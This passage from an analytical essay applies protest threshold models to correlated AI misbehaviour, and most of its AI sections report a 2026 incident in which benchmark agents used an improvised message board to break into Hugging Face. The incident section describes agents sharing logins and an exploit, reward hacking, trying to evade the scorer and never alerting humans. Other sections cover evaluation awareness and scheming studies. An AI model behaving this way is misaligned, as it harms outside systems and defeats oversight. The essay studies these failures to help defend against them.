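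This contradicts the central assumption of the threshold models. In Granovetter's model, a person who joins when 20% are marching will also march when 30% are, so the curve F never falls as the crowd grows, but in Hong Kong it did. If the 0.55 held for crowds of every size, a march 10 points larger than usual would lead to one 5.5 points smaller than usual, then one 3 points larger, and so on back to normal. A falling curve crosses the line F(r) = r only once, so there would be no tipping point.

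The result depends on few people, since the published percentages imply that only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. Among those who had guessed too high, one of the 113 who did not see the figure marched, compared with 18 of the 248 who did. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in turnout among those who had guessed too low is less certain. Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking the 0.55 literally, because the figure shown to students changed what they expected of the whole city as well as of their fellow students.

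### Why a bigger crowd might put people off

Seven years earlier, Slee had criticised the assumption of safety in numbers, which both Kuran and Lohmann make. Apart from his point about Tiananmen Square, he argued that many protesters want to provoke the authorities, so they are not looking for the safest crowd. The Hong Kong students' beliefs partly support his criticism, since they thought a crackdown was more likely at a larger march. They also thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, which should have encouraged people to join.

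Cantoni and colleagues suggest two other reasons for staying away from a big march. One is free-riding. If a march needs 50,000 people to impress the government and 100,000 are coming, one more adds little. Consistent with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march than others with the same political views. The other reason is that going to a small march shows more commitment. Marchers who had learned that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than marchers who had not seen the figure. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few marchers to compare.

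Slee also proposes that people may join large protests because large protests matter more, and because everyone in a divided country has to choose a side. If so, evidence that people follow the crowd would not show that they feel safer in it.

Cantoni and colleagues expect people's response to the size of a protest to depend on the setting. They point out that the Hong Kong authorities tolerated small marches, so a larger one could increase the risk of a crackdown. Where all protest was illegal, as in much of Eastern Europe before 1989, they think a crackdown was almost certain whatever the size of the crowd, and more marchers would only have spread the risk among more people. They also expect people to follow one another more in a single confrontation that will either topple a government or fail than in a yearly march.

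Leipzig fits neither description well. Its marches were weekly, and because the police had let the first large one pass, someone deciding whether to march on 9 October could reasonably have thought that a big turnout made shooting more likely. So the Hong Kong result may be relevant to 1989, but we can't assume it holds there.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of expected turnout on willingness to protest differs between groups. Anselm Hager and colleagues gave supporters of two German movements higher or lower estimates of turnout before protests that faced counter-protests. When they expected more people on their own side, supporters of the right-leaning movement became less willing to protest, while supporters of the left-leaning one became more willing. The experiments measured intentions rather than attendance.

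The effect might also reverse at a different level of participation, as Cantoni and colleagues accept. About 3% of the Hong Kong students marched, and people might free-ride at that level but follow the crowd when 30% are marching. An experiment of this kind measures the effect only over a narrow range of turnout, but predicting a cascade requires knowing it over the whole range.

### Classmates of classmates

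Chile's school registers cover a much wider range of participation. In 2011 hundreds of thousands of high-school students skipped school to demand changes to the education system. *Collective action in networks* (González, 2020) used daily attendance records for about 500,000 students on 16 June, the day of the first mass protest. It defined a student's network as everyone who had shared a classroom with them since 2007. The average network had 80 people, and 40% of them were at a different school by 2011.

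When the share of a student's network that was absent was 10 percentage points higher, the student was 4.9 points more likely to skip school, even after González accounted for the student's school, past attendance and grades. But members of a network may have similar parents and opinions, so this could be homophily rather than influence.

To separate influence from shared causes, González uses the fact that students' networks only partly overlap. Suppose Ana shares a classroom with Bruno, who used to share one with Carla. Carla now goes to another school and has never been in a class with Ana. She skipped school on 12 May, the day of an early protest that came from outside the high schools, and that makes Bruno more likely to skip on 16 June. If Carla's absence can affect Ana only through Bruno, any effect on Ana must be influence. González therefore measures how students responded to the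 part of their network's absence that is explained by the earlier absence of people like Carla.

With this method, the association fell from 4.9 points to 0.9. Some of the drop may reflect which students the method measures, but most of the original association was probably not influence. Even 0.9 could be too high if Ana and Carla have something unrecorded in common, such as a neighbourhood, which former classmates often share.

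González then let the effect vary with the share of a student's network that was absent. Students seemed unaffected until about half of their network was absent, and the effect was strongest at 60% to 70%. Granovetter's model predicts this pattern. But *Collective Action in Networks* (González 2018), an earlier version of the paper, put the start of the effect at 40%, so the exact point is uncertain. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because González says that a completely absent network raises a student's chance of absence by 20 percentage points, but his straight-line estimate implies 9 and a separate model gives 4.

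A sharp response produces a tipping point only if, at some level of absence, a 10-point rise leads to a further rise of more than 10 points. González estimates an average response well below that. His separate model cannot count as evidence against a tipping point because it assumes that there is only one equilibrium, which he says he cannot test. The data also leave out about 260,000 students whose schools have no attendance records for 16 June. Students had occupied some of these schools, and if a cascade ran its full course anywhere, it was probably in those.

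Absence is also an imperfect measure of protest. González estimates that 22% of the students who skipped school in Santiago went to the main rally. Others protested elsewhere or stayed at home. However, students with good attendance records responded more to their networks than students who were often absent, so the network effect is unlikely to reflect only truancy.

The Chilean students followed others and the Hong Kong students did the opposite, but the two results may be compatible. The figure given to the Hong Kong students covered participants in general, and Cantoni and colleagues did not expect it to change beliefs about close friends. González mentions a theoretical model in which people follow their friends but free-ride on everyone else. He also found larger effects in smaller networks and no sign that mobile internet coverage strengthened them, which suggests that students were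 responding to social pressure rather than news. If East Germans behaved like this, three workmates going to a march might have influenced a Leipzig resident more than the total turnout did.

### A founder's fellow students

Other researchers have used accidents in the spread of communication technology, much as the studies of West German television used gaps in reception. The most convincing case concerns VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join. These students brought in friends and relatives from their hometowns, so VK spread faster there. Those towns stayed ahead for years because existing users kept attracting new ones.

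*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compared 625 Russian cities after evidence of fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary elections set off protests. To estimate the effect of the social network VK, it used the number of students each city had sent to St Petersburg State University in the five-year cohort of VK's founder, Pavel Durov, controlling for the numbers sent several years earlier and later. A city that regularly sent many students might be unusual in other ways, but it is hard to see why sending more in exactly those years would make it readier to protest in 2011, except through VK.

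In a city with 10% more VK users, the chance of a protest on the first weekend was 4.6 percentage points higher, and 19% more people took part. The cities where VK later spread had not been more prone to protest before it existed, either in the last years of the Soviet Union or in the labour and social protests of 1997–2002 and 2005.

Every city learned of the fraud at about the same time, so it was a common shock. That shock alone would not explain why protest was more common in the home towns of Durov's fellow students. In this case, a shared cause and something that passed between people both mattered, and the design shows how much the second added.

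Enikolopov and colleagues also investigated how VK affected protest. Support for the government rose where VK was popular, which suggests that VK did not work by spreading criticism of the government. People in those cities were also less likely to say, a few weeks before the elections, that they were ready to protest, so a poll would have been a misleading guide to where protests would happen. The researchers conclude that VK made it easier for people who were already dissatisfied to act together. In larger cities, there was less protest when users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both.

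The effect appeared only where VK use was above a critical level. That level is the share of people using the network, not the share marching, so it may not reflect a tipping point in protest participation. The network may just be of little use for organising until enough people are on it.

VK could also have affected protest by helping people learn where and when to meet, how bad things were, and how many others would come. Cantoni and colleagues object that studies like this one, and those of Chile and Africa, combine these three effects. Only the last is part of a threshold model. Announcing the time of a rally on VK could have increased protest in a city even if nobody there cared how many others went.

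### Lightning and economic downturns

Manacorda and Tesei's *Liberation Technology* (2020) is the closest test of the combined account because it examines whether the effect of communication depended on economic conditions. They found that mobile phones in Africa led to more protest only during downturns.

Manacorda and Tesei studied Africa from 1998 to 2012, in squares about 55 km across. Phone companies might have expanded first into restless areas, or into quiet ones, so the study used lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage, to estimate the effect of phones on protest. This method assumes that lightning affects protest only through phones. As a check, they looked at the years before phones arrived and found no link between lightning and protest.

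When a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. When the economy was doing well, coverage made no difference. The effect was stronger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the government controlled the traditional media, all conditions that applied in East Germany.

The combined account predicts this interaction, and the pastor study found it in polluted towns. In the model from the reflection problem, influence multiplies the effect of a change in circumstances. If a downturn would by itself raise participation by 4 points, participation rises by 4 / (1 − 0.3), or 5.7 points, in a place where J = 0.3, and by 8 points in a place where J = 0.5. Without a downturn, there is no effect to multiply, so the two places look the same.

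But the pattern does not prove there was a tipping point, because the multiplication occurs even when J is too small to produce one. Nor does it prove that people were following others, since each person might have learned separately by phone how bad the economy was. Manacorda and Tesei used a survey of individuals to separate these two effects. A 10-point rise in others' participation raised a person's own chance of protesting by about 6.5 points. Phone owners seemed to respond more strongly both to the economy and to other people, a finding they call suggestive. Lightning gave them independent variation in phone coverage but not in others' participation, so the 6.5-point estimate depends more heavily on their model.

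The study shows that falling growth and communication reinforce each other over a year or two, but it gives no direct evidence about slower causes such as the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Source of chance variation | Main assumption | Effect on a person when 10 points more of the others take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantoni and colleagues, Hong Kong | Random choice of who learned others' plans | The figure affected students only by changing the turnout they expected | down 5.5 points |
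| González, Chile | Absences among classmates' former classmates | They reached a student only through the shared classmates | up 0.9 points |
| Enikolopov and colleagues, Russia | Home towns of the VK founder's fellow students | Those towns were not readier to protest for other reasons | not measured |
| Manacorda and Tesei, Africa | Lightning | Lightning affected protest only through phone coverage | up 6.5 points, from survey data |

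The figures are only roughly comparable because they refer to different groups of "others". All three are below 10, so on average the response was too weak to make participation self-sustaining. In the straight-line model, influence would turn a shock that directly brings out 10% of people into a total turnout of about 6% in Hong Kong, 11% in Chile and 29% in Africa. These averages don't rule out a steeper response at some levels of participation, and there is some sign of one in the Chilean data.

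### Looking for imitation in the totals

Each of these designs needs detailed data and either an experiment or a lucky accident. Some researchers have hoped to avoid these requirements by finding a pattern in totals that only imitation would produce.

The physicists Quentin Michard and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud proposed a test to separate imitation from independent action in 2005 and applied it to birth rates, mobile phone sales and the way applause dies away. The test compares how fast a change is at its peak with how long its fast part lasts. When two changes have the same total size but the fast part of one lasts half as long, that one must be twice as fast at its peak if people act independently. If people imitate one another strongly, it is only about 1.6 times as fast (2 to the power of two-thirds), because less of the total change falls inside the fast part.

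The bell-curve model from the earlier worked example shows the difference when thresholds are spread widely enough that the crowd grows smoothly instead of jumping. Suppose the mean threshold falls steadily, and define the fast part as the period when the crowd grows at no less than half its peak speed. Reducing the standard deviation of thresholds from 45 to 42 points makes the fast part 3.5 times shorter but the peak speed only 2.4 times as high. Without imitation, a fast part 3.5 times shorter would come with a peak speed 3.5 times as high.

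This test is unlikely to work for 1989. The rule describes smooth changes, but the collapses look like jumps, whose speed depends on how quickly people react to one another. Even if the rule applied, it would be hard to distinguish the two relationships with only six countries. The test also requires outside pressure to have changed smoothly and in much the same way everywhere. Otherwise, a suitable set of common shocks could produce the pattern expected from imitation.

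Another proposed signature is rising variance near a tipping point. Small disturbances, such as a rumour that brings out a few more people than usual, happen all the time. Their effects fade more slowly as the tipping point gets closer, so they build up and turnout becomes more erratic. The table uses the worked example's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Mean threshold | Share of a small disturbance left after one round | Variance of turnout, compared with no influence |
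|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 1.01 times |
| 35% | 21% | 1.05 times |
| 30% | 62% | 1.6 times |
| 29.2% | 85% | 3.6 times |

The calm state disappears at a mean of just over 29%, so most of the increase in variance comes very late. If the mean falls by one point a year, the variance rises by about half in the five years from 35% to 30%, then more than doubles in the next ten months. A year of weekly counts would estimate the variance only to within about 20% at best, so an observer might not be sure of the warning until the last few months. If a large event pushed the crowd past the tipping point while the mean was still 35%, there would be almost no warning. In a country like Kuran's starting case, where nobody protests, there are no fluctuations to measure.

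False alarms are a worse problem. They can occur even in the earlier common-shock example, where nobody influences anybody. About 1% protest when the safety level is 15, and about 13% do when it is 33. A small fluctuation in safety changes turnout eight times as much at 33 as at 15, so the variance is about 64 times higher. Rising variance can therefore indicate that many people are close to acting, which is useful to know, but it can't show that they would act because of one another. Bigger disturbances would also raise the variance.

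### What identification needs

The successes and failures of these designs suggest three requirements for separating influence from shared causes in a protest:

1. **Variation in what people believe others will do, from a source unrelated to their own views or circumstances.** A random draw is the best source because nobody's opinions can affect it. Variation in access to news or phones is a weaker substitute, since it changes several beliefs at once.
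2. **A separate measure of disposition, taken before people act.** Otherwise someone whom the crowd persuaded looks the same as someone who was about to act anyway. People may hide their dispositions even in a survey. When Cantoni and colleagues asked Hong Kong students directly, 22% supported violence in pursuit of political rights, but a list experiment that hid individual answers put the figure at about 39%.
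3. **A record of order and contact, showing who acted when and whose actions they could see.** González could trace influence because the registers dated every absence and the enrolment records showed who had shared a classroom. The Hong Kong experiment had no such record, so it shows how students responded to a number, but not how one student's decision to march would have affected the next student's.

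## Do AI systems misbehave together because of shared causes or mutual influence?

Nobody recorded who saw whom marching in 1989, but developers often keep everything their AI systems read and write. If those systems misbehave together, the records may include the order of events and the messages between them. Such a record exists for July 2026, when several hundred AI agents broke into another company's computers. People had already worried for several years that AI systems might fail together.

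### A failure that comes all at once

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the worry its best-known form. Developers train AI systems by trying out huge numbers of policies (ways of behaving) and keeping those that score well. He argues that a sophisticated policy that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Developers would struggle to weed it out, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice rewards seeming nice.

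Christiano does not know how common such policies would be. He finds it somewhat reassuring that training changes policies gradually, because a system might then acquire roughly the right aims before it can fake them.

In his scenario, influence-seeking systems behave well for a long time, apart from occasional failures such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point, influence-seeking systems gain more from abandoning their work than from continuing it. He expects the widespread failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, and the disruption puts others in conditions unlike those of their training, so they misbehave too.

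The scenario combines two mechanisms. If every system stops complying because recovery has become impossible, they are all responding to a common shock, without needing information about one another. If each failure disrupts the conditions in which other systems work, the systems affect one another without copying one another. Christiano's phrase "correlated automation failure" covers both. His argument doesn't depend on which mechanism is at work, but prevention might, because cutting the links between systems would slow the second and do little about the first.

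He also points out that people who deal promptly with small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Similarly, in Rubin's model, centralised governments suppress minor dissent well but suffer larger cascades.

### Translating the terms

| Term | In 1989 | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Structural cause | Stagnation, debt, the loss of the Soviet guarantee | Shared training, shared weights, weak oversight |
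| Threshold | Share of others who must be marching before a person marches | Share of other systems that must have misbehaved before this one does |
| Cascade | People march because others have | Systems misbehave because others have |
| Common shock | Moscow's change of policy | A faulty task or a new instruction that reaches every system |
| Preference falsification | Supporting the government only in public | Behaving well only when observed |

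A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to what it reads. A company can run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights. The comparison with 1989 fails on this point because no two East Germans were identical.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of misbehaving on a given day, about 20 will misbehave each day, and very rarely more than 35. Now suppose instead that the copies share a flaw and all meet the same conditions each day, and that those conditions trigger the flaw on 2% of days. The average rate is still 2%, but on most days no copy misbehaves, and on one day in fifty all 1,000 do. That would look like a very fast cascade, although the copies had no contact with one another.

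Identical copies of a model in identical circumstances would have identical thresholds. If the threshold were zero, all would act at once, and if it were higher, none would act first. The kind of cascade Granovetter described requires thresholds that differ. Copies differ only in their circumstances, such as their task, their instructions, what they have already read, and the randomness with which a model picks its words. A copy's threshold therefore depends on its situation and could change within an hour.

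Copies of an AI system are even more alike than friends who think alike, so one copy's misbehaviour is evidence about what the others would do, even if they never learn of it. A correlation between two copies' behaviour therefore shows almost nothing about whether one influenced the other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models that work through long tasks on a computer) on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, which became a message board.

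Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons.

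| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The same agent looks for a way into a restricted dataset at Hugging Face and asks the board about logins |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working logins and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | That agent finds a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another agent soon confirms it and tells the board |
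| 11 July, from about 06:00 | The share of the board's agents taking part climbs quickly from about 20% |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large fraction of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began to spread rapidly, over 90% joined it. The rise from 20% to 90% within hours looks like a cascade in a threshold model, but such a curve proves little, as with the Leipzig crowds.

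Outside events also shaped the totals. The board grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process caused the sudden drop on 12 July by shutting the agents down. A historian with only hourly message counts might have attributed both the growth and the decline to the agents' influence on one another.

### What the agents had in common

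The agents already had much in common before any of them read a message, starting with their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of the gap may arise because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

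Most of the agents also shared weights. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. This does not show that the research model was more inclined to misbehave, because neither organisation reports what share of all the agents launched were copies of it.

Their training had also prepared them for this. OpenAI says it usually keeps agents isolated from one another, but lets them delegate work and communicate in a fraction of training samples. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the official communication tool had invented their own channels and been rewarded for it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

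The strongest evidence for a shared cause is that new agents began exchanging messages within a day of starting, although all earlier messages had been erased. Agents had been using a message board in June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that held it, which erased every message. New agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages on a board again. About five hours later, another agent that did not know about that board set up the one that became the main board. The practice therefore arose at least twice with no old messages to copy.

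Some influence from past agents may have survived the erasure, however, because copies of the research model had gone through training while an earlier board was in use, and that training could have left traces in the weights. By the July tests, any such influence would have been a structural cause.

Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents, like OpenAI's, have improvised message boards. Similar training methods are a likelier explanation than imitation between companies, but there are too few reports to conclude much.

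Another shared cause is weak oversight. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later preliminary tests, the company found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when it used the instructions and software that surround its products.

### What the agents got from one another

These shared causes explain why many agents were ready to cheat, but they can't easily explain why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on the same morning. Most had been on the board for hours, working on other schemes. The agents' weights and assigned tasks did not change at six o'clock on 11 July, but the news on the board did. After reading about the weakness, one agent dropped an earlier project because it judged that Hugging Face now mattered more, and it set up a place on the board to organise the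 attack.

Agents that arrived later provide a rough comparison. Those that found the board while the attack was growing joined very quickly, though they had much the same training and the same kind of task as agents that had arrived two days earlier and started on something else. OpenAI's launch schedule largely determined when each batch arrived, and that schedule presumably had nothing to do with how willing the agents were to break rules.

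But the newcomers of 11 July found two new things on the board, a large crowd of participants and a method that worked. Only the crowd is relevant to a threshold model. If an outsider had posted the same method on a public website, the agents might have used it just as readily, regardless of how many others did. An agent that shares a discovery changes what others can do, as Hungary did when it opened its border.

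Even without thresholds, when each agent decides for itself whether to take part, the size of an attack can depend almost entirely on communication. Suppose, in an invented example, that one agent in 1,000 could find the weakness alone. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and on average 1.2 will. If the agents can share what they find, one discovery lets all 1,200 exploit the weakness.

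The agents' stated reasons mostly fit this picture. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, the program that would mark its work | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
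| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program it had to attack restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents wanted information about the scorer. Agents on the board believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues think they were wrong, because OpenAI had not included such a check. The belief came from a published paper about ExploitGym, which is a shared cause, but it also spread through the board. The board's founder passed it on in a message to the agent that took over the founder's work. So even a goal that nearly all the agents shared may have come partly from other agents.

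None of the table's seven categories covers whether others were already taking part, so the table cannot show how often that mattered. It clearly mattered to some agents. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent cited both a shared cause, the impossible task, and its peers' behaviour, but the quotation does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

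Better evidence of influence comes from agents that acted against their own interests, because a shared goal such as passing the test would not by itself lead an agent to give up its own chance of passing. Some agents deliberately ended their runs or risked failing their tasks so that others could learn something about the scorer. One promised to do this, then tried to postpone it. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, saying that the result would save hundreds. The first agent then reasoned that it would go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

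Influence also restrained agents at least once. An agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent gave up the idea. Such restraint was rare, and none of the agents alerted a human.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others, as some of the Hong Kong students may have done. The agents usually took up a job on the board without much thought about whether it would help them, which removes one brake on a cascade. Training may again be the cause, since an OpenAI researcher suggested that agents trained to collaborate may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, J, the strength of influence in the reflection problem, was itself partly a product of the agents' shared training.

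### Copying and inventing

For one small innovation, investigators could use the logs to tell imitation from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. Five hours later a second agent, annoyed by the clutter on the main board, had the same idea, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had seen the first mailbox. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying they found.

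They could tell shared causes from mutual influence because they knew what each agent had looked at and written while deciding. Dates alone would have shown several mailboxes appearing within a couple of days, which fits either explanation. The agent that founded the board misread this pattern. It saw others posting messages and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had prompted them.

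No similar analysis exists for the 700 agents in the attack. The investigators' data cover only agents that used the board, so the main thing missing is a comparison group. Tens of thousands of other agents ran on the same benchmark, and knowing how many of them tried to break into outside systems on their own would help show how much the board contributed.

The records have other weaknesses. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they did not have time to closely check the classification of the 100 agents. At least 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, apparently as small tests. A chain of thought may also leave out what drove a decision.

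OpenAI's diagnosis includes both shared causes and mutual influence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company blamed four patterns: reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend), refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. An isolated agent can show the first two patterns, but the last two require other agents. The logs support this diagnosis fairly well, except that most agents did not need to get the goal of beating the scorer from another agent. The logs do not show that agents joined in simply because many others had.

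The incident matches Christiano's scenario only in part. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting influence, and most of the activity at Hugging Face had died down before the company cut off access. But they collectively abandoned what their developers intended, so quickly that people had little time to respond.

### Experiments on groups of models

Experiments can supply the comparison groups that the incident lacks. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two copies picked a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each copy remembered only its own recent games and was not told it belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on a single name.

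The agreement came from interaction and not from shared weights alone, because copies choosing by themselves spread their choices over the list of names. Even where individual copies showed no preference between names, groups tended to settle on some names more often than others, so testing one copy would not have revealed what the group would do. Granovetter warned against the reverse inference, from a crowd's behavior to the dispositions of its members.

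The researchers then added copies that always insisted on a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name, showing a tipping point under controlled conditions. The number needed varied greatly between models. But the game rewarded copies for matching one another, which gave them a strong reason to conform, so the experiment does not show that a model would follow others into something it would otherwise refuse to do.

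*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), by Weng, Chen and Wang, tests models without rewarding them for matching. Models answered reasoning questions after seeing other agents' answers, and sometimes gave up correct answers when the others agreed on a wrong one. This is also influence, since the researchers chose the other agents' answers. A model may take several matching answers as evidence, which is Lohmann's mechanism, or it may simply tend to agree.

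Models that never interact can also fail alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their developers and designs differed. Using several companies' models therefore gives less protection against a joint failure than the number of companies suggests.

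One model can also influence another through training data, and the result can later look like the effect of a shared cause. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls. The trait generally passed on only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights. In this experiment a shared origin made influence possible, much as pollution made East German towns more responsive to pastors' contacts.

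### Behaving well when observed

The closest AI counterpart to preference falsification is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

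A model can get better at recognising tests without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes an OpenAI training run aimed at improving capabilities. During that run, the share of test cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, the model took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, so part of its good behaviour depended on believing that it was being tested.

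The study's main success was that extra training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the training also made the model more likely to say that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be better concealment, although the researchers found that awareness of being tested did not account for all of it.

Tests could understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of tests, recognises 20% of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the tests it does not recognise is 4% / 0.8, or 5%. If it silently recognises 60%, that rate is 4% / 0.4, or 10%. Counting only the cases where the model mentions a test misses silent recognition, just as counting only the East Germans who complained to a party secretary would have missed those who kept quiet.

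Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Infratest had no comparable way to learn how East Germans would behave if nobody were watching.

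The Hugging Face agents do not fit the idea that models behave well under observation very well, because they knew they were taking a test and cheated anyway. Many tried to hide the cheating from the automated scorer, but they discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought and rarely showed interest in deceiving people. They were responding to a grade, whereas the models in the Apollo study were responding to a check on their conduct, and a model could be careless about one and cautious about the other.

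Evaluation awareness could also make a common shock look like a cascade. If every copy of a model recognises tests by the same clue, all of them will pass the same tests. If they then move to work where the clue is missing, they could all begin to misbehave within a short time. In Kuran's theory, people who hide their views need to see others step forward first, but these copies would need only the same change in their surroundings.

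## What would it take to read the warning signs of AI defection correctly?

After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, people will want to count how often AI agents misbehave over time. The count is useful, but groups of agents that pose very different risks can have the same count.

### Three fleets with the same record

Suppose three companies each run a fleet of 1,000 agents. In every fleet, an agent working alone misbehaves in 1% of runs. A tester tells randomly chosen agents that a certain share of the others have defected. She also gives some agents the same cue, such as an urgent deadline. The table shows invented results.

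| Share of agents that misbehave | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that nobody has defected | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Told that 5% have defected | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Told that 20% have defected | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Told that 50% have defected | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Given the shared cue | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Fleet A has no tipping point. About 10 of its agents misbehave in each round of work, and learning of this doesn't make the others more likely to do so. Mass defection would therefore require hundreds of separate failures at once.

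In Fleet B, agents respond to one another, so Granovetter's equation applies. If x is the percentage that has defected and F(x) is the percentage that misbehaves on learning this, the tipping point is where F(x) = x. F(5) is 3, which is below 5, and F(20) is 30, which is above 20, so the tipping point lies between 5% and 20%. If the rate rises evenly between those two measurements, it climbs 27 points over 15, or 1.8 points for each point of x:

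F(x) = 3 + 1.8(x − 5) = 1.8x − 6.

Setting this equal to x gives 0.8x = 6, so the tipping point is x = 7.5%. If 6% of the fleet defects, the share falls to 4.8%, then 2.9%, and settles at about 1.7%. If 10% defects, the share grows to 12%, 16%, 22%, 34% and 58%, then 90% or more. This assumes an even rise, which the tester could check by adding a group told that 10% have defected.

Fleet C has about 10 incidents a round until the cue arrives, and then about 900. Its agents do not influence one another.

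Fleet A's company should retrain or replace its agents to change their disposition, while Fleet C's company should remove the cue or train its agents to withstand it. Cutting off communication between the agents would not help either company.

For Fleet B, a falling incident count can be misleading, while cutting communication can help a great deal. Suppose retraining lowers Fleet B's rate by one point at every level, so that an agent working alone never misbehaves. The incident count drops to zero, but F(x) in the middle range becomes 1.8x − 7, and the tipping point moves only from 7.5% to 8.75%. Now suppose the company instead leaves the agents as they are but ensures that they learn of only half the defections. The next round's share is then F(x/2), which is 3% when 10% have defected, 30% when 40% have, and 90% when all have. Above the everyday rate, this share is always less than x, so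 the tipping point disappears, although the everyday incident rate barely changes.

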